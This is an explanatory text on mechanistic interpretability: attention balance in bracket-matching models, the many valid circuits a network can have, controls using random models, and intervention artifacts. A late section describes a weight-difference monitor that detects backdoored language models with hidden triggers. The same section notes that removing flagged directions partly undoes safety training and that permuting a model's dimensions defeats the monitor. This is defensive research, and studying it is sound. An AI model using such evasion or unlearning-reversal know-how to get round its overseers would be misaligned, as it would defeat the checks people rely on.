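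The cancelling part can also be in a later layer. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in the small language model GELU-4L, where later components erase what an early attention head wrote to the residual stream. Direct logit attribution, a common method that translates a component's output directly into token scores, gives misleading results there because it ignores the erasure. The two position inputs of the line-break feature described earlier cancel in a similar way.

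### Matching brackets

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied how much a single part of a model can vary in a task with a well-known solution. Their models learn a *Dyck language*, the set of correctly nested strings of brackets of several types. For example, "[()]" is allowed but "([)]" is not. After "[()", the only closing bracket allowed is "]".

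The textbook method uses a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. Each opening bracket goes on the stack, and each closing bracket removes its partner. One would therefore expect a *stack-like* attention pattern, in which a head attends to the most recent opening bracket without a partner. Ebrahimi and colleagues reported such patterns in trained transformers in 2020, and Yao and colleagues constructed weights that produce them in 2021.

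Wen and colleagues analyse a two-layer transformer whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth, which is the number of brackets still open at that point. The second layer does the remaining computation.

#### The balance condition

Let $o$ be the first layer's vector for an opening bracket and $c$ the vector for its partner. Let $q$ and $q'$ be the vectors of any two closing brackets that leave at least one bracket open. The *balance condition* on the second layer's query-key matrix is

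$$(o - c)^\top\, W_K^\top W_Q\,(q - q') = 0 .$$

A head may score an opening bracket higher or lower than its partner, but the difference must be the same no matter which closing bracket is attending.

The proof inserts matched pairs into a text. A pair such as "()" doesn't affect which bracket has to close next, so a perfect model's prediction can't change however many pairs we insert. Write $M$ for the query-key matrix and $W_V$ for the combined value and output matrices. Before softmax divides by the total, one pair contributes

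$$p = e^{\,o^\top M q}\, W_V\, o \;+\; e^{\,c^\top M q}\, W_V\, c$$

to the head's output. The model then scales this output to length 1, so the division makes no difference (the scaling step also subtracts an average, which we can ignore here). If the original text contributes $r$, then after $n$ inserted pairs the output is

$$\frac{r + n\,p}{\|r + n\,p\|} .$$

Unless $p$ is zero, this approaches $p/\|p\|$ as $n$ grows, and $r$ disappears from the result. Suppose $r$ has length 1 and $p$ has length 0.1. One extra pair has little effect, but 100 pairs contribute ten times as much as the original text, and the model can no longer identify which bracket is open.

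So $p$ has to be zero for the model to be right at every length. The two terms then point in opposite directions and have equal length, which gives

$$(o - c)^\top M\, q = \ln\frac{\|W_V c\|}{\|W_V o\|} .$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $q$, so the left-hand side is the same for every closing bracket, and this is the balance condition.

An analyst who knows the bracket vectors can check the condition directly from the weights. The condition requires the coefficients connecting $o - c$ on the key side with $q - q'$ on the query side to be zero. A decomposition along these directions would therefore find a property shared by every perfect model of this kind.

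#### What the condition leaves open

With two bracket types and a maximum depth of four, six kinds of closing bracket matter as queries. Each can attend to 17 kinds of token, including a start token, which gives 102 attention scores. The balance condition imposes 40 equations on these scores, so 62 can vary freely if the head has enough dimensions.

Wen and colleagues prove that the condition is also sufficient, meaning that when it holds, some choice of the remaining weights gives perfect predictions. The result requires linearly independent bracket vectors and a hidden part with six layers instead of the two in an ordinary transformer.

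The text "[()" shows how different the patterns can be. Let "[" and "(" have orthogonal unit value vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$, and let the start token contribute nothing. The final ")" is the attending token.

| Head | Start | [ | ( | ) | Value vector of ")" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | $-b_2$ |
| Prefers opening brackets | 6% | 44% | 44% | 6% | $-7.4\,b_2$ |
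| Stack-like | 0.7% | 98% | 0.7% | 0.7% | $-b_2$ |

In each case the contributions of "(" and ")" cancel, and scaling the rest to length 1 leaves $b_1$, so the hidden part gets the same input from all three heads. The second head attends to ")" much less than to "(", but its value vector for ")" is longer, so the two contributions still cancel.

Uniform attention satisfies the balance condition trivially, because a query-key matrix of zeros makes both sides of every comparison equal. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention in both layers can generate Dyck languages of any length. The first layer counts opening and closing brackets to find the depth, and the second adds everything up so that the pairs cancel. When they fixed all attention scores at zero and trained the rest of the model, it reached over 99% accuracy, so someone examining only its query-key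 matrices could not find out how it solves the task.

The restricted first layer makes a perfect stack-like pattern impossible for some texts. In "()([]", the first and second "(" have the same type and depth, so the head has to give them equal scores, although only the second is still open. The paper argues that the restriction doesn't weaken its conclusion, since removing it can only add solutions. But finding out whether training usually reaches the stack-like solution requires testing models with an ordinary first layer.

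### What trained models do

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models predicted closing brackets from the preceding text with at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns were mostly not stack-like and varied with the random initialization.

To measure the difference between two patterns, the authors add up the squared differences between all their entries. They averaged this over 40 random starts, using the text "]](((())))":

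| Models compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary first layer, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Ordinary first layer, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| Restricted first layer | 0.24 |
| Random attention patterns | 2.85 |

Two attention patterns can differ by more than the random baseline. Two heads that put all their attention on different tokens differ by 2 at each position, or about 32 over the whole text. In other runs, with a slightly different architecture and three layers, the last layers of separately trained models differed by about 24, while random patterns differed by 3.33. The heads in those last layers had learned sharp but different patterns. The first layers of the same models differed by less than 0.1.

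The figure of 0.24 deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The theorem proves that many solutions exist for models with a restricted first layer, yet such models ended up with similar patterns when trained from different random starts. The paper suggests that the restriction itself guides training. Changing the learning rate or the way the first layer encodes depth still produced different patterns. We therefore can't tell from the number of possible solutions how varied the trained ones will be.

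#### Balance and longer texts

The models did much worse on texts of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Among models with a restricted first layer, those that violated the balance condition more tended to be less accurate on these long texts, as the derivation predicts. A further experiment penalized models during training whenever placing matched brackets in front of a text changed their predictions. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long texts.

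The penalty acts on the model's predictions, so the improvement doesn't prove that a better-balanced query-key matrix was the cause. In a repeat of the experiment with incomplete sequences, in which some brackets stay open, the correlation between balance and accuracy disappeared, though the penalty still helped.

The theory is also of little use for models that predict well but not perfectly. A second theorem allows small prediction errors and shows that one pair's effect then shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the text. But it requires an extremely small loss, because the model has to be accurate even on the least likely text. With two bracket types, a depth of four and equal chances of opening and closing, the loss would have to be below $10^{-39}$ for the shortest texts the theorem covers.

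The theorem does not fully carry over to standard transformers, which add the head's output to the stream before scaling, whereas the theorem's model scales the output first. In a standard model, the contribution of the open brackets would shrink toward zero as a share of the attention average as the text grows, so balance is no longer enough for perfect predictions at every length. The paper argues that a similar condition is still necessary.

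### The same matrix in two different models

Besides the bracket results, which concern attention, the same paper has a theorem about any single weight matrix in a transformer. The theorem belongs to research on "lottery tickets", small networks hidden inside larger ones.

Suppose the target is a transformer with $L$ layers, and a second, wider transformer has $4L$ layers and random weights. According to the theorem, one can, with high probability, closely approximate the target by setting some of the larger model's weights to zero. This works because sums of random numbers can come close to almost any value. Ten random numbers have 1,024 subsets, each with its own sum, so keeping the right subset and deleting the rest can approximate a chosen weight.

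The proof uses $2L$ of the layers to imitate the target and prunes the other $2L$ so that they pass their input on almost unchanged. These idle layers can be anywhere in the model.

For any matrix in the large random model and any two target models that behave differently, we can prune the large model once for each target, both times making the chosen matrix part of an idle layer. The two pruned models then contain identical versions of that matrix but behave differently. This is the reverse of the symmetries discussed earlier, where different matrices give the same function.

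The theorem is correct, but it rules out only a general guarantee that a matrix read in isolation identifies the function of the whole model. The shared matrix is in a layer that does nothing, so it is no surprise that reading it doesn't show what the other layers do. The models also come from pruning random weights, not from training. Under the theorem, a matrix in a trained model can still contain a lot of information about what that model does, and the links between corpus statistics and weights described earlier show that some do.

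### Parts and whole networks

Wen and colleagues limit their conclusion in the same way. They call a method "myopic" if it examines only individual components, and they write that their results don't contradict research that aims for a circuit-level understanding of a particular model.

The query-key matrix of the second head in the table above suggests that closing brackets hardly matter, but reading it together with the value matrix shows that matched pairs cancel. An attention pattern also needs context, even when it looks meaningful. A four-layer transformer trained to copy its input had heads that attended to closing brackets, which has nothing to do with copying. The model could copy through the residual stream without those heads.

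Several later papers examine whether analyzing all the parts of a model together leads to a single explanation, as it should if the problem is studying the parts in isolation.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They looked for explanations in two ways.

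The first way starts with the network. The researchers tried deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections, and kept the 85 remaining subnetworks, or *circuits*, that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit.

The second way starts with an algorithm and searches for its intermediate steps in the network. A match counts as perfect if changing a step in the network always has the same effect on the output as changing it in the algorithm. A test of two algorithms produced 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

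As hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

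These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that one can always get another faithful circuit by changing the coordinates of an existing one or adding a variable that doesn't affect the output. Still, the 159 matches include two different algorithms, so merging similar circuits would not remove that conflict.

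Méloux and colleagues give the case for and against requiring a single explanation of a network. Several explanations may serve equally well if the purpose is to predict or control a model, just as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different quantities but make identical predictions. But the usual criteria are too weak for finding out what the network really does, and preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out in their experiments. They suggest stricter criteria that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out.

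### Matching any algorithm to any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more extreme result about *alignment maps*, the invertible functions that researchers often apply to a layer's vector before looking for an algorithm's variables in it. To test a map, they replace the part of the transformed vector that should hold a variable with the same part from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the map can be any invertible function, then for every algorithm that solves a task and every network that solves that task, some map passes this test.

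The theorem assumes that there are at most countably many possible inputs, that each layer's vector still identifies the input, that some vector in each layer can produce any given output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm. Under these conditions, a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the vector and substitutes another vector that gives the desired answer, so the algorithm is in the map rather than the network.

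Experiments show that this can happen. One experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should continue with "Juana". It tested an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched Pythia models almost perfectly before training, when their weights were still random. On a simpler task, the match with untrained networks was over 80%.

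*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an old philosophical worry that almost any physical system can count as carrying out almost any computation. The theorem shows that causal requirements don't prevent this if the translation between network and algorithm is unrestricted, although many had assumed that stricter requirements such as these would.

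Sums of concept terms have far less freedom because their directions are linear. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps matched almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly with its ability. Sutter and colleagues think this favours linear representations but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned some of the task too.

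In another check, the test sentences used names that had not occurred in the training sentences. The flexible map failed, probably because it had memorised the training names.

Sparse autoencoders, linear readouts and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a brain-imaging study that used standard statistics and found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

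### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can test whether the alternatives they find really differ.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this exhaustively for small groups of neurons. The questions take two steps, for example from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the first step alone. This made the models prefer "Simba" to "Scar", and had a similar effect on most of the other questions, while random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In many cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer:

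| Model | Questions where the whole group changed the answer | Of these, questions with two separate sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, which makes sense if a smaller change is enough to alter that answer. The subsets may be redundant parts of one mechanism, so the result doesn't show that the models have two. The study is also small and has a single author.

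*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) offers the most encouraging answer. Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The paper concludes that the circuits were different samples of the same computation. Its tests can detect real differences, since they did so in small transformers trained to use two separate rules.

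However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst has to make and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The two results don't contradict each other, because Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the inputs. Circuits that look different may or may not do the same thing, and comparing their connections isn't enough to tell. Makou and colleagues tested this by running each circuit on the inputs used to find the others.

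## Checking a reading before relying on it

Before judging a claim about a model's weights, readers should work out how much it asserts, because evidence that supports a modest version may be irrelevant to a stronger one.

| Claim | Test | Control | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The matrix has a component along this direction | Compute the coefficient, with normalisation and position included | The same number of random directions | Random directions often give coefficients as large |
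| Training put it there | Compare the trained weights with the starting weights | An untrained copy and a second seed | The component was already there at the start |
| The model uses it on real inputs | Remove the term and measure predictions on held-out text | Remove a random term that changes the scores as much | Both removals have similar effects |
| It causes this behaviour | Give the component its value from another text and see if the output changes as predicted | Replace the whole vector, and try unrelated tasks | The component has a far larger effect than the whole vector, or unrelated tasks change too |
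| This is the whole mechanism | Replace everything else with values from other texts | New kinds of prompts, and a nonsense task | The circuit fails where the model succeeds, or the method also "explains" nonsense |
| A given concept is absent | Search for it in several ways | Plant a similar concept and search for that | The search misses planted concepts |

A claim can pass one of these tests and fail an earlier one, as with the partly frozen image classifier, which depended on layers that training did not change. Effectiveness and helpfulness are suitable measures for the third test.

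Claims that a concept is absent, unlike other claims, require evidence that the search would have found the concept if it were there. An analyst can test the search by planting known connections in copies of the model. Even if the search finds all 20 of 20 planted connections, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

### Random directions and random models

Testing random directions shows what values the matrix would give for directions with no meaning. If the analyst picked the best of many pairs of directions, the fair comparison is with the best of equally many random pairs, not with the chance baseline for a single pair.

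Running the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model tests every step, including how the analyst finds and labels concepts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and several random versions of each. One version replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, and another kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest. The paper also used the models saved before training.

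A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder, then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

Random transformers can get good explanation scores because they preserve information about which token they received. One feature in an untrained model responded to the word "trainers", which is easy to explain but doesn't reflect anything learned. The trained model also had broader features, such as one for economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this difference by calculating how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but not in random ones. Random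 versions of the smaller models also had relatively low explanation scores, so the standard scores can sometimes distinguish trained models from random ones.

Connections in an untrained model's weights can also have readable labels at both ends, so such labels are not evidence that a trained model learned the connection.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this control into a significance test. Apply the same method to $B$ randomised models and count the number $b$ that score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

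$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B} .$$

With 19 random models, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. The comparison tests only whether random computation could produce the score, so an explanation can still be wrong even if the result is significant.

A different control keeps the trained model but restricts what the dictionary can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed the feature directions at random values, kept them close to random values, or fixed the patterns that activate the features. These restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits of the model, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72.

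The directions in the version that stays close to random values can still align with concepts much more closely than random directions would. Each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, but it can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any concept. In the experiment's 2,304 dimensions, a purely random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a concept.

The same paper gives a reason to distrust claims that a model lacks a concept. It trained four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. A rare concept can therefore be present in the model but missing from a dictionary that explains most of the variance.

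### Second seeds and held-out data

Training a second model with a different random seed tests whether a result depends on one lucky initialization. But two models trained on similar data can also share side effects, so a result found in both may still be one.

Held-out data should include more than fresh texts of the same kind. If two explanations predict the same output on every text in a collection, adding more texts like them won't distinguish between the explanations. The most useful texts are those for which the proposed explanation and its alternatives predict different outputs.

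### Interventions that create their own effects

Removing a component can disturb a model for reasons unrelated to the information that component carries. Suppose a component always writes a value between 4 and 6. Setting it to zero gives the later layers an input they never usually receive, so the loss may rise even if the variation between 4 and 6 is useless. Replacing the value with its average, 5, avoids this problem. But if the component normally writes either 0 or 10, the average is also a value it doesn't normally write, and using the component's value from another text is better.

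According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), many common intervention methods push a model's vectors outside their natural distribution. Sometimes this is harmless because the change doesn't affect the later layers, but sometimes it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates such an idle pathway with a network of three hidden neurons. For an input $x$, they have the values

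$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3 .$$

The neuron $h_1$ tracks the input but doesn't affect the output, $h_2$ is always zero, and the output comes entirely from $h_3$. If we run the network on $x = 1$ and set the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ to its value at $x = 5$, the hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output changes from 1 to 5. The output changed because we made $h_2$ nonzero, which no input does, so the result wrongly suggests that this direction carries the input to the output.

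Replacing all of $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their values for $x = 5$ exposes the problem, because the hidden values become $(5, 0, 1)$ and the output stays at 1. Checking the size of the change would not have revealed it, because the misleading change is half as long as the natural difference between the two inputs.

This also happens in language models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a case from the 2023 paper in which changing one direction in a hidden layer reduced a model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while replacing the layer's whole output increased it by 8%. But a direction that the 2023 paper accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than replacing the whole vector. A larger effect from a single direction is therefore a warning sign of an idle pathway but doesn't prove there is one, and other researchers have argued that such effects can still be meaningful.

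*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason. Several interventions that agree are better evidence than one, particularly if they use only values that occur in real texts.

### Small circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Training a model with far fewer non-zero weights can make its weights easier to check. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every neuron and channel outside it was fixed at its average value.

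The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One circuit has nine connections and determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. Two neurons detect the opening mark and its type. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Removing the circuits from the full models badly damaged performance on the tasks.

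The best evidence comes from a circuit that closes nested lists. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. If this reading is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake. The reading predicted both mistakes, and neither had been used to find the circuit.

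A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to be as efficient.

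#### Readable circuits that the model doesn't use

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, but showed that the search for circuits can also produce mechanisms the model doesn't use.

In one task, the model had to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". Drori then replaced the correct answers with nonsense, so that male names required "is" and female names required "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 neurons and channels that was over 95% accurate on the nonsense task. On the real task, a circuit of about 10 neurons and channels reached a similar loss. The method therefore favours real behaviour somewhat, but it can also find a circuit for something the model never does.

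Circuits extracted for real tasks also worked differently from the full model. One head attended strongly from the last word to the name in the full model, but in the extracted circuit it attended equally to every word and relied on value channels that were active almost only on names. Some channels also changed meaning. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit.

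A circuit can reach the required loss on the prompts used to find it and still fail on new ones. Drori tested this with sentences of the form "when [first name] was at the store, [second name] urged", followed by "him" or "her" to match the first name. In the training prompts, the two people always had different genders, so choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name worked equally well. The full model can't have relied on that shortcut, because it was right 89% of the time on such prompts and 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Drori ran the circuit search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the required loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

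Drori set removed parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori writes that averages might have given more faithful circuits, although those circuits would have had around 100 parts even for the simple pronoun task. Normalisation made the circuits look better than they were, because removing parts shrinks the residual stream and the final normalisation then magnifies what remains. Keeping the original scale made the circuits much larger, and it improved their performance on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in another.

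These results are a criticism of the search method, not of training models with sparse weights. Gao and colleagues had also acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. In that test, an analyst must be able to replace supposedly irrelevant values with any values the model produces on ordinary text, and to swap values that supposedly mean the same thing.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses a common standard that is easier to meet. It calls a circuit faithful if removing all connections outside the circuit leaves the model's behaviour on the task unchanged. Drori's examples show that a circuit can nearly meet this standard on one set of prompts and still work differently from the model.

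A replacement for part of a model can match the output without following the same steps. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, raises this concern about transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example from a toy model whose true computation is known. A transcoder spanning several layers replaced a chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts without changing the model's behaviour.

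### Finding what fine-tuning added

A more practical use of weights is to find out how someone has changed a model. Many organisations release fine-tuned models without the data they used. If the original model is available, anyone can subtract its weights:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{original}} = \sum_r \sigma_r\, p_r q_r^\top$$

The subtraction removes everything the two models share, including leftovers from their random start. In every layer, *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the 20 output directions $p_r$ with the largest singular values from the attention-output matrix and another 20 from the last matrix of the hidden layer.

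The monitor runs ordinary conversations through the model and records the range of cosines between the model's vectors and each direction. It then flags any new text with a cosine outside the range for that direction. With $t$ directions and $n$ recorded conversations, the expected rate of false alarms is at most about $2t/n$, because an ordinary new text is equally likely to rank anywhere among the recorded conversations for each direction. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this bound is about 4%.

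The authors tested models with backdoors, which follow harmful requests when a secret trigger appears, and models that had been through training to forget or block certain content:

| Change to the model | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, low-rank fine-tuning, four types | 97–100% | 100% |
| Backdoor, low-rank fine-tuning, any of three triggers | 27% | 67% |
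| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, three types | 93–100% | 93–100% |
| Backdoor through poisoned human feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 86% | 91% |
| Forgetting hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 34% | 36% |
| Blocking harmful content | 89% | 95% |

False alarms on ordinary conversations stayed below 1% for the backdoors and below 2% for the other models. The 93% to 100% detection rate for backdoors in the paper's summary leaves out the model in the second row. Two of that model's triggers were "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations, so the monitor had probably learned to treat them as normal. For a similar model with rarer triggers, the detection rates were 53% and 70%. The lower figure for full fine-tuning is also an average over 15 checkpoints, one of which had a rate of only 62%.

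The directions also have causal effects. In the model trained to forget hazardous biology, removing the flagged components raised accuracy on biology questions from 31% to 56%, compared with 64% before that training, so the method can also partly undo safety training. This result required a more sensitive monitor, with a false-alarm rate of 8.5%.

The method is unreliable without the original model. Decomposing the fine-tuned weights, rather than their difference from the original weights, caught every triggered prompt in two of five models, but in two others it flagged triggered prompts no more often than the false-alarm rate of about 10%. An attacker could also reorder the model's internal dimensions, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes the subtraction meaningless. The defender would notice an unusually large difference between the models, but would still have to undo the reordering.

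Zhong and Raghunathan also used the method to audit a model by reading the conversations at the extremes of each range. The audit can reveal a backdoor only if its trigger occurs in those conversations, whereas the monitor works best if the trigger doesn't occur in them.

If the audit doesn't find a topic, that is only weak evidence that the topic is absent. Political content made up about 2–4% of the sampled fine-tuning data for the language model OLMo, but none of the summaries of directions mentioned politics. The paper suggests that the data may not have changed the model's behaviour. The summaries can also lose information. For one direction in Llama, two of ten conversations were political, but the ten-word summary didn't mention politics.

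### One reading taken through every test

All numbers in this example are invented. An analyst claims that a head matches "currency" on the query side to "country" on the key side. In the text "Ken flew home to Japan, where the currency is the", the model predicts "yen" with 60% probability. An earlier layer has copied "currency" into the last token's vector, and the head attends from there to "Japan".

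With normalisation included, the coefficient for the pair is 0.9, and it hardly changes over distances of 1 to 20 tokens. Coefficients for random directions have a standard deviation of 0.1. The analyst chose this pair from 10,000, and the largest of 10,000 random coefficients would be about 0.4. The pair's coefficient is more than twice that, so the matrix has the component.

The coefficient was 0.04 before training, so training put the component there. The analyst trains five more models from new seeds and finds the two directions again in each. The largest coefficient in any head is between 0.7 and 1.0 in four of the models and 0.3 in the fifth, which is about the same as in untrained copies. Training therefore usually builds a similar component, but the fifth model may have learned a different solution.

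In 5,000 fresh texts, the country token typically contains 1.2 units of "country" and the attending token 1.5 units of "currency". The term therefore adds 0.9 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.62 to the attention score. Removing the term reduces attention to the country from 48% to 15% and raises the loss on the next token by 0.20. Removing a random term that changes the scores by the same amount overall reduces this attention only to 46% and raises the loss by 0.01, so the model uses the match on real text.

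To test how the "country" component of the key for "Japan" affects the answer, the analyst replaces it with its value for an ordinary noun in another text. The probability of "yen" falls from 60% to 38%. Replacing the whole key with the noun's key reduces it to 35%, so the component accounts for most of the key's effect. Predictions of Japan's capital don't change. If replacing the whole key had left the probability at 58%, the analyst would have had to suspect that this pathway contributes little to the answer.

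The head is only part of the mechanism. When the analyst keeps only this head and the parts it depends on, and replaces everything else with values from other texts, the probability of "yen" drops to 12%. Adding three more heads brings it back to 55%. But in new texts that mention two countries, this larger circuit picks the right currency only half the time, compared with 85% for the full model. It seems to pick the currency of whichever country is nearer in the text, which the analyst could not have seen from the original texts.

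Finally, the analyst wants to claim that the head does not match "currency" to "company". The coefficient for this match is 0.05, well within the range of chance. To see what the search could have missed, the analyst adds matches of known strength to copies of the head, using concepts whose directions also have to be estimated from examples. The search finds 19 of the 20 matches added at a strength of 0.5, but only 4 of the 20 added at 0.2. A strong match between "currency" and "company" is therefore unlikely, but the head could still contain a weak one.
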